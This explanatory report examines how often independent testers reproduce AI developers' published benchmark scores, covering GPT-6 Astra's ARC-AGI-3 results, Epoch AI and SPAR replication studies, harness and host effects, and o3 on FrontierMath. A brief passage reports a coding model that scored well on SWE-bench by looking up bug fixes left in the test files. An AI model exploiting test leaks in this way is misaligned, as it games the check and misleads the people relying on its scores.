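# How often outside testing confirms AI developers' claims about capabilities and timelines

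## What AI developers claim and who checks it

AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train AI models, announce each new model with claims about it. They publish test scores, compare the model with its rivals, describe the work it can do, state its price and often promise something for a later date. Most of these figures are self-reported, meaning the developer both measured and published them. On the same day or later, an organization outside the developer may run its own test, review or audit, called an outside check. An outside check confirms a claim if its result matches the claimed one within a stated tolerance, or if what the developer promised has happened by the stated date.

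### Five claims in one announcement

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced the model GPT-6 Astra. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mixes five kinds of claim that need quite different evidence.

One kind of claim is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on whether it finishes and how few moves it needs.

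A model's score depends on the test conditions, including the harness and the reasoning effort. The harness is the software that sets the model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. Reasoning effort is how much computation the model may use on a question before it answers. According to the footnotes on the launch page, OpenAI ran ARC-AGI-3 in its own harness, and each score in the results table is the best from any effort setting.

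The page also opens with a ranking, in which Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A ranking needs a measurement for every model in it, and it can flip with the choice of test. OpenAI's own table has Astra at 61.2 on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5.1, a model from its rival Anthropic, at 65.7. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra leads by 97.6% to 87.8%. (That lead is 9.8 percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages.)

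Rankings are also less reliable when models are tested under unequal conditions. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, and Fable ran at its maximum reasoning effort while Astra ran at the "xhigh" setting. Maximum effort presumably helped Fable's score, but it would also have raised the cost that OpenAI compared with Astra's.

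Other claims are about ability in real work. OpenAI credits Astra with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" on demanding professional tasks. It supports this with benchmarks of computer use and with quotations from customers, including the trading firm Jane Street and the legal software company Harvey. Of this evidence, outsiders can rerun only the benchmarks.

The fourth kind of claim is about cost. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word), which any customer can confirm from the bill. The cost of a finished task is harder to establish, because models differ in how many tokens they use. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports tests by Artificial Analysis in which Astra, at maximum effort, cost 75% more per task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

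Finally, OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers access "over the coming days". A page for business customers from the following week, also titled *GPT‑6 Astra*, describes the model as available in ChatGPT Work, in the coding product Codex and through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI therefore largely kept this promise, though it was a very easy one to keep because the model already existed.

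One statement from the launch fits none of the five kinds. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI executives think the model could mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities in all areas. That conclusion is drawn from scores, and whether it holds depends on how AGI is defined. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that built ARC-AGI-3, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but declined to call the model AGI.

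The figures in a developer's claim can change after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five metrics within hours. Astra's rate of hallucination (confident false statements) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can also rerun a test under new conditions until the number improves. Not all the edits favoured OpenAI, since two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark went up. But the drop of almost ten points in Claude's FrontierMath score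 is larger than the noise OpenAI described. Anyone checking a claim should first save a dated copy of it.

### Who does the checking

What outside testers can learn about a model depends on their access to it. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so testers can run it on their own machines without further help from the developer. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, so testers either pay for access like other customers or arrange with the developer to test it before release.

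Epoch AI, a research group funded mainly by philanthropic grants, reports its own results only for models it can run, which excludes any that a developer keeps for internal use. It uses the same documented settings for each model and repeats some tests up to 16 times. Artificial Analysis, a commercial firm, runs its own tests on released models and combines the results into indexes, including the one in OpenAI's table.

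ARC Prize keeps some of its test questions secret. To test a closed model, it has to send those questions to the developer's servers, so it requires the developer to agree not to keep them. It acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. It published its Astra results the day the model launched, so it must have had access beforehand.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. It has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, according to Wikipedia's article on METR.

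Two of the checkers are government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency, tests closed models under voluntary agreements with developers and can download open-weight models, including Chinese ones, without asking. The UK institute also tests unreleased models by agreement, focusing on dangerous abilities such as hacking.

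None of these bodies is fully independent of the companies it tests. Five AI laboratories sponsor ARC Prize's work on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize discloses its donors, gives them no access to the secret questions and has an academic panel review its methods. OpenAI's launch page quotes praise from staff at both ARC Prize and Epoch AI. Still, ARC Prize published a much less flattering figure for Astra on the same day, which is decent evidence that the money and early access did not stop it from publishing unfavorable results.

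### Four strengths of confirmation

"Independently confirmed" can mean any of four things, here in rising order of how much a pass tells someone who wants to rely on the model:

1. Repeat in the developer's setup. An outsider runs the same benchmark with the developer's harness and settings. A pass rules out an invented or miscalculated number.
2. Neutral repeat. An outsider runs the same benchmark in a harness that is identical for every developer's model. A pass means that the score does not hang on the developer's own software.
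3. New test. An outsider sets different questions that call on the same ability. A pass makes it unlikely that the model had merely memorised a benchmark or that its developer had tuned it to one.
4. Real use. People get the promised result in their own work.

ARC Prize tested Astra in both OpenAI's harness and its own neutral, standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's harness, matching the published figure, but its best result in the standard harness was 62.7%. The claim that Astra leads on this benchmark holds in both setups, because 62.7% was also a record for the standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as OpenAI's own table does, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web admitted that it had made this comparison.

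The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are both informative, and ARC Prize regards them as measuring different things. The lower score shows how the model compares with others through one minimal interface, and the higher score shows how well it does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Any paying software developer can turn those features on, so customers may get results closer to 99.9%, and a claim that a neutral test fails to reproduce can still hold in real use.

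Results from new tests were more mixed. OpenAI presented Astra as "a new generation of intelligence", and the ARC-AGI-3 result, which an outsider repeated in OpenAI's setup, seems to support that. But the claim failed on a new test, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where The Next Web reported that Astra scored 61, the same as Sol. A broad index is arguably a poor test of learning unfamiliar games. That objection applies less to OpenAI's claim that Astra is the best model for software engineering to date. On Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, Astra scored 67 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70. OpenAI's table has no score for Fable 5.1 on that index.

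Outside testers can also support a claim with a new test when they can't repeat the developer's own. OpenAI's hallucination figures, 12.2% for Sol and 4.2% for Astra, come from an internal benchmark. Reuel and Hardy complained to Forlini that its documentation omits even the number of questions. On Artificial Analysis's benchmark of factual knowledge, which uses its own definition of hallucination, the rate fell from 92% to 51%. The two benchmarks give very different rates, but both show a large improvement.

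OpenAI also said that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without written reasoning and found that the length of task it completes half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes, measured by how long a person would need. This is in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers who tested Astra for the paper had not expected models to pass 7 minutes until about 2028.

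At launch, almost all the evidence about real use came from OpenAI. Its page for business customers offers more customer quotations and stories from its own staff, such as engineers who used Astra to find a memory problem and cut a delay in Codex to one twenty-fifth of its original length. These accounts may well be accurate, but OpenAI chose them, and readers can't tell how many customers tried the model and were disappointed.

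### The denominator problem

A natural starting point for judging a new claim is the base rate, the share of similar past claims that outside checks confirmed, but there is very little data for calculating one. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), which compared developers' scores with outside ones, tracked 447 models and 291 benchmarks as of March 2026. Only 15 of the benchmarks, about 5%, had enough scores from both sources for a comparison. The project found 194 usable pairs of scores, fewer than one for every two models.

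Suppose (the numbers are invented) that developers make 100 claims of one kind, and that outsiders check 20 of them and confirm 15, or 75%. The true share for all 100 claims could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the 80 unchecked claims would survive a check, to 95%, if all of them would. The 75% is a good estimate only if the checked claims resemble the unchecked ones, as they would in a random sample.

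Outside testers don't choose models at random. Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases from the main laboratories. ARC Prize picks models at its own discretion and can't test everything it is asked to. For its verified leaderboard, it requires commercial providers to take in more than $10 million a month. Cost narrows the choice further. ARC Prize's written policy caps a run at $10,000, but every Astra run it published cost over $17,000, so either the policy is out of date or Astra got an exception. Outsiders can't check some claims at all. OpenAI describes nine of the 40 rows in its results table for Astra as internal tests.

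This selection could bias the base rate in either direction. Large developers expect scrutiny and have reputations to lose, so their claims may hold up better than those of obscure companies that nobody tests. But surprising claims attract more checking and are probably wrong more often than ordinary ones. There is no good estimate of either effect.

Pooling all claims into one figure would make matters worse, because the five kinds differ so much in how easy they are to check and to get right. If outsiders confirmed all of ten published prices but only two of ten productivity claims (again, invented numbers), the pooled rate would be 60%. That would be far too low an estimate of the chance that the next price is confirmed, and far too high for the next productivity claim. Each kind of claim needs its own base rate, and for the rarely checked kinds that rate will be based on only a few cases.

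## Repeating the same benchmark

Two studies have compared developers' benchmark scores with the scores outsiders got when they repeated the same benchmark on the same model. Epoch AI looked at eight leading models on a single benchmark and found that developers' scores were about one percentage point higher on average, a gap small enough to be chance. SPAR Research looked at 194 pairs of scores from a range of benchmarks and found that developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average.

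### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates get 65% of them right, and skilled people from outside the field get 34% even with access to the web. The model picks one of four answers to each question. The test requires no tools and very little software, so two testers have fewer ways to run it differently than they would with, say, a programming benchmark.

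Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. It compared the developer's own score, published in release papers, blog posts or model documentation, with the score from Epoch AI's runs. It also calculated a standard error for each of its scores, which measures how far the score could be off by chance.

Dividing the gap between the two scores by the standard error gives a number called z. For GPT-5, OpenAI claimed 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2, so z is 1.2 divided by 2.2, or 0.55. If only chance separated the two scores, a gap at least this large would occur 59% of the time, a probability called the p-value. Epoch counted a gap as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05, which requires a z above 1.96 or below −1.96.

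| Model | Claimed (%) | Measured outside (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
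| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

None of the eight gaps is significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by asking a model each question many times and counting the most common answer.

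Only seven of the rows test a developer's own claim. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for this model, so Epoch used a figure from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Of those seven claims, three (43%) are within one point of Epoch's score, six (86%) are within two and all seven are within three, so the confirmation rate depends on the tolerance.

Six of the seven claims are above Epoch's score, and on average the seven claims exceed it by 1.1 points. If a claim were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least six of seven would be too high only one time in 16. If the seven errors are independent, the average has a standard error of about 1.0 point, which puts the true average between −0.9 and 3.1 points. That range is consistent with accurate reporting, but also with a modest tendency to overstate scores.

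For a single model, the test can only catch large exaggerations. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a gap has to reach about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Anthropic could have claimed 79% for Opus 4.1, almost six points more than Epoch measured, and still passed.

The test is also probably more lenient than it needed to be. A model that gets about 70% of questions right has a standard error of roughly 3.3 points on any fresh sample of 198, so most of Epoch's uncertainty seems to come from the small number of questions. But the developers used the same 198 questions. If these happen to suit a model, they raise both scores, and the effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. That leaves the variation between runs, which should be smaller. However, Epoch's method leaves out the variation in the developer's own run, which makes the test less lenient.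 Comparing the two sets of answers question by question would be more precise, but developers would have to publish theirs.

Because Epoch chose one model per developer, it also left out a claim that was known to have failed replication. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, a statistically significant gap (z of about 3.3). Epoch attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings but couldn't find the exact cause, noting that testers often don't report their prompts. If this model had replaced Opus 4.1 in the table, the seven claims would have exceeded the measured scores by an average of 2.3 points instead of 1.1.

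Outside testers sometimes disagree about the same claim. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asked about two Gemini scores published by Google, 82.8% and 86.4%, after finding results 3 to 4 points lower both on Artificial Analysis and in their own runs with OpenAI's test software. Epoch's table also lists 86.4% as the claimed score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Epoch's own result was 1.6 points lower. With a tolerance of two points, Epoch's result would confirm Google's claim, while the Artificial Analysis result would not.

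All of these models are now old, and repeating the study on current ones would be less informative. GPT-6 Astra's best score in Artificial Analysis's testing is 96.3%, and a developer whose model really scores that high can overstate the score by at most 3.7 points.

### 194 pairs from three databases

Sam Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), assembled a much larger set of pairs for *Close, But How Close?*, using published scores rather than retesting the models. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists three sources. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 outside scores, and LLM Stats, a website that gathers developers' announcements, supplied 2,315 self-reported ones. Another 353 came from Epoch AI's database, which holds both kinds. Few of these 7,699 scores could be paired, mainly because most benchmarks appear in only one source.

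The databases use different names for the same model, such as "GPT-5 (high)" and "gpt-5-high", so Donahue had a language model match them. It first worked out which names belonged to the same developer, then grouped each developer's models and gave every match a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below 0.85, the language model answered the same prompt three more times with increasing randomness. The match stood if all three answers agreed, and otherwise went to manual review or was thrown out. Benchmark names went through the same procedure, which also had to separate different years of the same test.

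Each pair then got a grade for how comparable its two scores were:

- Gold pairs have the same version of the model, the same version of the benchmark and the same method of testing.
- Silver pairs are uncertain on one of those three points.
- Bronze pairs have test methods that are known to differ.

The average excess over all 194 pairs is 5.0 points, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55. SPAR Research doesn't give separate averages for Gold, Silver and Bronze pairs on its website, though comparing them would help show how much of the excess comes from unequal test methods. It describes the 194 pairs as verified, meaning that they passed the checks on model, benchmark and methodology. That seems to rule out Bronze pairs, but it isn't clear whether an uncertain Silver pair counts as having passed.

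The individual gaps also vary widely. If the pairs are independent, an interval that narrow from 194 pairs implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so many developers' scores must be either too low or far more than five points too high. SPAR Research also reports that the gaps are skewed to the right. A minority of very large gaps raises the average, so the typical gap is probably smaller than 5.0 points.

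One passage on the methodology page conflicts with the headline result. Its example of a matched pair is MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. SPAR calls this 0.2-point gap "typical of the overall mean over-reporting bias", but the overall mean is 5.0 points, 25 times larger. The gap could be typical of the median, given the skew, but the passage refers to the mean. The most likely explanation is careless wording, since two other pages of the site give the 5.0 figure along with the same 194 pairs. Those two pages do differ on smaller details, such as the number of benchmarks, which is 291 on one and 350 on the other.

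SPAR's own audit of the study found 27 problems with the method, and it lists three of the serious ones: a bias towards reasoning models in the choice of model variants, rough rules for putting scores on a common scale, and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. The cut-offs matter a good deal when a few large gaps largely determine the average. A single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the verification, so any systematic mistake it made would affect the whole data set. If it paired a developer's score for a strong variant of a model with an outside score for a weaker one, the developer would appear to have exaggerated. Such mistakes probably raise the average more often than they lower it, because developers tend to advertise their strongest variant.

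### Repeats of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models rarely present outside results, even though these models ought to be the easiest to check. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that only eight contained any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two of the 40 copied at least some of the scores for rival models from other reports, so one unusual figure can spread from paper to paper.

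The most successful recent repeat tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) tried to reproduce three of the model's scores. Two were on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and one was on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. OpenAI had not said which tools the model used in its tests, so Mavrin gave the model tasks without defining any tools and recorded which tools it tried to use anyway. He then built a harness with those tools and the message format from the model's training.

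His results were close to OpenAI's. On SWE-bench Verified, he measured 60.4% at high reasoning effort and 53.3% at medium effort, compared with OpenAI's published 60.7% and 53.2%. On AIME, he measured 91.7%, compared with OpenAI's 90.4%. All three claims pass at a tolerance of two points, and the two SWE-bench Verified claims also pass at half a point.

The match on SWE-bench is slightly less exact than it looks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes SWE-bench runs on a fixed subset of 477 tasks, while Mavrin used all 500. OpenAI's 60.7% would be between 57.9% and 62.5% on the full set, depending on how the model did on the other 23 tasks. In the high-effort test, Mavrin also restarted runs that had exceeded the model's memory, which may have raised his score, and he knew which scores he was trying to reproduce. Still, the repeat makes it very unlikely that OpenAI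 invented or badly miscalculated its scores.

Someone looking only at the public SWE-bench leaderboard would have concluded the opposite. The larger gpt-oss-120b has a published score of 62.4% and a leaderboard score of 26%. Mavrin attributes this 36-point gap to the leaderboard's generic harness. He also lists Devstral Small 2, a coding model from Mistral, at 68.0% in its developer's harness and 56.4% on the leaderboard.

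Another attempt failed even with the developers' help. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a test of OpenSWE-32B, an open-weight coding model with a claimed score of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The testers used the harness configuration the developers had sent them, with the same temperature, context length and step limit, and measured 44.0%. They ran only 100 of the 500 tasks and could not be sure that every detail matched. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap. The claim is unconfirmed but not shown to be false, because the subset may have been unusually hard or an undisclosed part of the setup may matter a great deal.

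These gaps are easier to judge alongside the differences among outside testers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected AIME 2025 scores for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B published by three companies that did not develop it: 92.92% from Red Hat AI, 90.36% from NVIDIA and 89.48% from Li Auto. The competition has only 30 problems, so the whole range amounts to about one problem. On the MultiChallenge benchmark, NVIDIA reported 58.29% for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 45.34% from the benchmark's owner. Such differences are not new. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Every Eval Ever* that LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta, had scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU because the testers used different harnesses.

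The outside score can also be the wrong one. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public collection of test results, and compared the old and new scores answer by answer. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed. On a reasoning test, the official records for the model Pythia contained empty answers, which had earned zero points. In the new run, Pythia gave real answers and scored low, but above zero. They could not compare scores on one benchmark because the two runs had drawn different examples.

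There is some evidence that these errors raise developers' published scores more often than they lower them, which would make the scores too high on average. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reran embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with many reasonable wordings of the instructions. Most models' published scores were above the median of their reruns. The paper compares this to researchers trying several analyses and publishing the best, but notes that it needn't be deliberate. A developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

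### Agreement within five points

The largest collection of repeated scores is in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which gathers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of its 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% have scores from only one party, and just 180 have scores from both the developer and an outsider.

The team looked for disagreements of more than 5% of the scale, which is five points on a test scored out of 100. It found 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores were further apart than that. The other 87, or 48%, agreed. (The paper also gives a much lower rate of disagreement, 7.2%, for all combinations with more than one reporter. Many of those presumably contain no two scores on the same metric, so there was nothing to compare.)

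These figures don't quite measure how often developers' claims are confirmed, because they count disagreements between any two organizations, including two outsiders, regardless of which reported the higher score. They also depend heavily on which results are in the collection. By November 2026 the project's website, Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, reported 21% disagreement between parties, implying 79% agreement. The collection had grown from about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric to about 135,000. The added results are a more plausible reason for the rise in agreement than a sudden improvement in everyone's testing.

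Donahue's data may imply a lower rate. If his gaps followed a bell curve with an average of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 11, only about a third of the claims would be within five points of the outside score. The true share is probably higher, because in a skewed distribution a few very large gaps account for much of the spread and the rest are closer together. All seven claims in Epoch's comparison are within five points.

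### Why the two averages differ

If both studies' standard errors are accurate, a difference as large as the one between Epoch's 1.1 points and Donahue's 5.0 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the difference. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows that testers use different prompts and temperatures even for GPQA Diamond, yet developers' scores on it match independent runs. Donahue's 15 benchmarks presumably include some that are more sensitive to the setup. A few large gaps would be enough to matter, since ten as large as the one for gpt-oss-120b would add almost two points to an average over 194 pairs.

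Epoch also ran every model itself, usually many times, whereas Donahue used existing scores. Most of his outside scores come from Artificial Analysis, which tests all models under its own standard conditions. Some of the 5.0 points could therefore come from developers' own setups, as with Astra on ARC-AGI-3, and some could come from matching errors. The published average doesn't separate these from exaggeration.

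Finally, Epoch's seven claims cover only the best models from large companies, while Donahue's set is broader. Seven claims is also a very small sample, as the effect of swapping in Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed. Donahue has far more pairs, but several can come from the same model or developer and share quirks, so his interval of 3.51 to 6.55 may be too narrow.

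## Why the same test gives different scores

Two honest testers can give the same model the same benchmark and get scores more than ten points apart. Each tester has to choose the wording of the prompt, the harness, the amount of computation and, for an open-weight model, the company that runs it. A developer can also try several combinations and publish the best result without reporting a false number.

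### Changing one thing at a time

Epoch AI measured some of these effects separately. It compared four common implementations of GPQA Diamond, which use different prompts and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. When Epoch ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. But scores varied about as much when Epoch kept the implementation the same, so the six-point range is not good evidence that either setting matters for this model on this test.

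The harness has a much clearer effect, at least when the model has to use tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, by up to 15. Weaker models seem to depend more on the harness. Epoch suggests using a standard harness to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do.

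Scores for open-weight models can also depend on the host, because many companies host these models and testers often rent access from one. Epoch ran GLM-4.6, another Chinese open-weight model, on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else constant. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the model scored around 80% at the best hosts and below 40% at the worst, on a test where random guessing would score 25%. Some hosts refused requests when they were busy, sent back empty or cut-off answers, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Amazon's service didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120b, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

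Careful testers would disagree less than this, because in this experiment Epoch counted a question as wrong if the host still returned an error after three retries. For its published scores, Epoch normally retries until no errors remain. But hosts made more mistakes with the newer GLM-4.6 than with established models, and outsiders most want to test a model when it is new.

Even the connection between the harness and the model can change the score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test with a simulated customer, differed by 23 points between its own programming interface and the standard one.

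Mistakes in the test environment can raise scores as well as lower them. The coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench, but The Decoder reports that the test files contained each software project's later history, including the bug fixes, and that the model looked up the fixes.

Sometimes the questions change too. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 (42%) of the 350 problems in FrontierMath. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). FrontierMath scores from 2025 are therefore not comparable with those from late 2026.

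### Publishing the best of several runs

Suppose a model's true score is 80%, and its scores on repeated runs follow a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs would typically score about six points higher than the worst, the same range Epoch AI found on GPQA.

A developer who runs the test ten times and publishes the best result will report a score about 3.1 points too high on average, while the score from a single run would be right on average.

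The bell curve determines the size of this error. The best of ten runs falls below a given level only if all ten do. For this to happen half the time, each run needs a 93.3% chance of falling below that level, because 0.933 to the tenth power is about 0.5. On a bell curve, 93.3% of results lie below the point 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or 3 points above it in this case. The best run therefore has a 50% chance of being more than 3 points too high. Its average error is slightly larger, at 1.54 standard deviations or 3.1 points, because the best run is occasionally much too high.

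The first few extra runs have the largest effect. The best of two runs overstates the score by an average of 1.1 points, the best of five by 2.3 and the best of twenty by 3.7. Publishing the average of ten runs would avoid this bias and reduce the noise to about 0.6 points.

The effect on rankings is more serious. If two models are equally good, but one developer publishes the best of ten runs and the other publishes its only run, the first model will rank higher ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest and ten of them belong to the first developer.

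Readers can rarely tell how many runs a developer made. What varied between the runs also matters. Choosing the luckiest of ten identical runs doesn't help customers, but if a developer tries ten settings and one is really better, customers who can use that setting can benefit.

### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 with a score of over 25% on FrontierMath. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Dataconomy (2025) reported that Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, had measured about 10%. The two tests used different amounts of computation, different versions of o3 and different sets of questions.

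Computation probably explains most of the gap. OpenAI's Mark Chen said the 25% came from aggressive settings for computation during the test. OpenAI had also published a lower score for o3 in December, which Dataconomy reports matched Epoch's result. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, put OpenAI's two figures at no more than 10% and at least 25%. He didn't know what the higher figure meant, but suggested it might reflect extreme computation, extra tools or a majority vote over many attempts. He was fairly sure the public couldn't get that performance. If both figures came from the same version of o3, the settings alone could move its score by 15 points.

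The model had also changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, was tuned for chat, and had less computation available. On ARC-AGI-1, an older puzzle benchmark, the preview had scored 76%, or 88% with more computation. The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a fair score. These figures may exaggerate the difference between the models, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

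The question sets mattered less. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If Epoch's set included all 180 and the model failed the other 110, it would still have scored 15.5%, above the 10% that Epoch measured.

Epoch's settings may also have lowered o3's score. In November 2025, Epoch began letting models use ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly hitting the limit.

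OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had a similar gap, and in this case OpenAI reported a score for a model it was releasing. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares the score of over 32% that OpenAI reported for o3-mini using a tool to run Python code with the 11% that Epoch measured in its own harness.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding and got it shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding.

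This access is a good reason to trust OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores less, but it doesn't explain the gap between 10% and 25% very well, since OpenAI had the same access when it produced its lower figure. Epoch published the 10% figure even though the funding could have made it reluctant to embarrass OpenAI.

The 25% claim is unconfirmed and will probably remain so, because OpenAI didn't release the preview model. The 10% score was much more useful to anyone deciding whether to use o3 in April 2025.

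### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, is easier to explain because ARC Prize ran both tests itself. It used its secret questions, tried six levels of reasoning effort in each harness and published the cost of each run (rounded below to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, OpenAI's harness (%) | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's harness |
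|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than its best result in the standard harness. It also cost less to run in OpenAI's harness at every effort level. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens in OpenAI's.

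The scores differ because the two harnesses carry over different information from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes. OpenAI's harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps Astra's private reasoning and summarizes the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI argued for these two settings five weeks before the launch in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after each move in the standard harness. It also lost its oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed a sixth as many output tokens.

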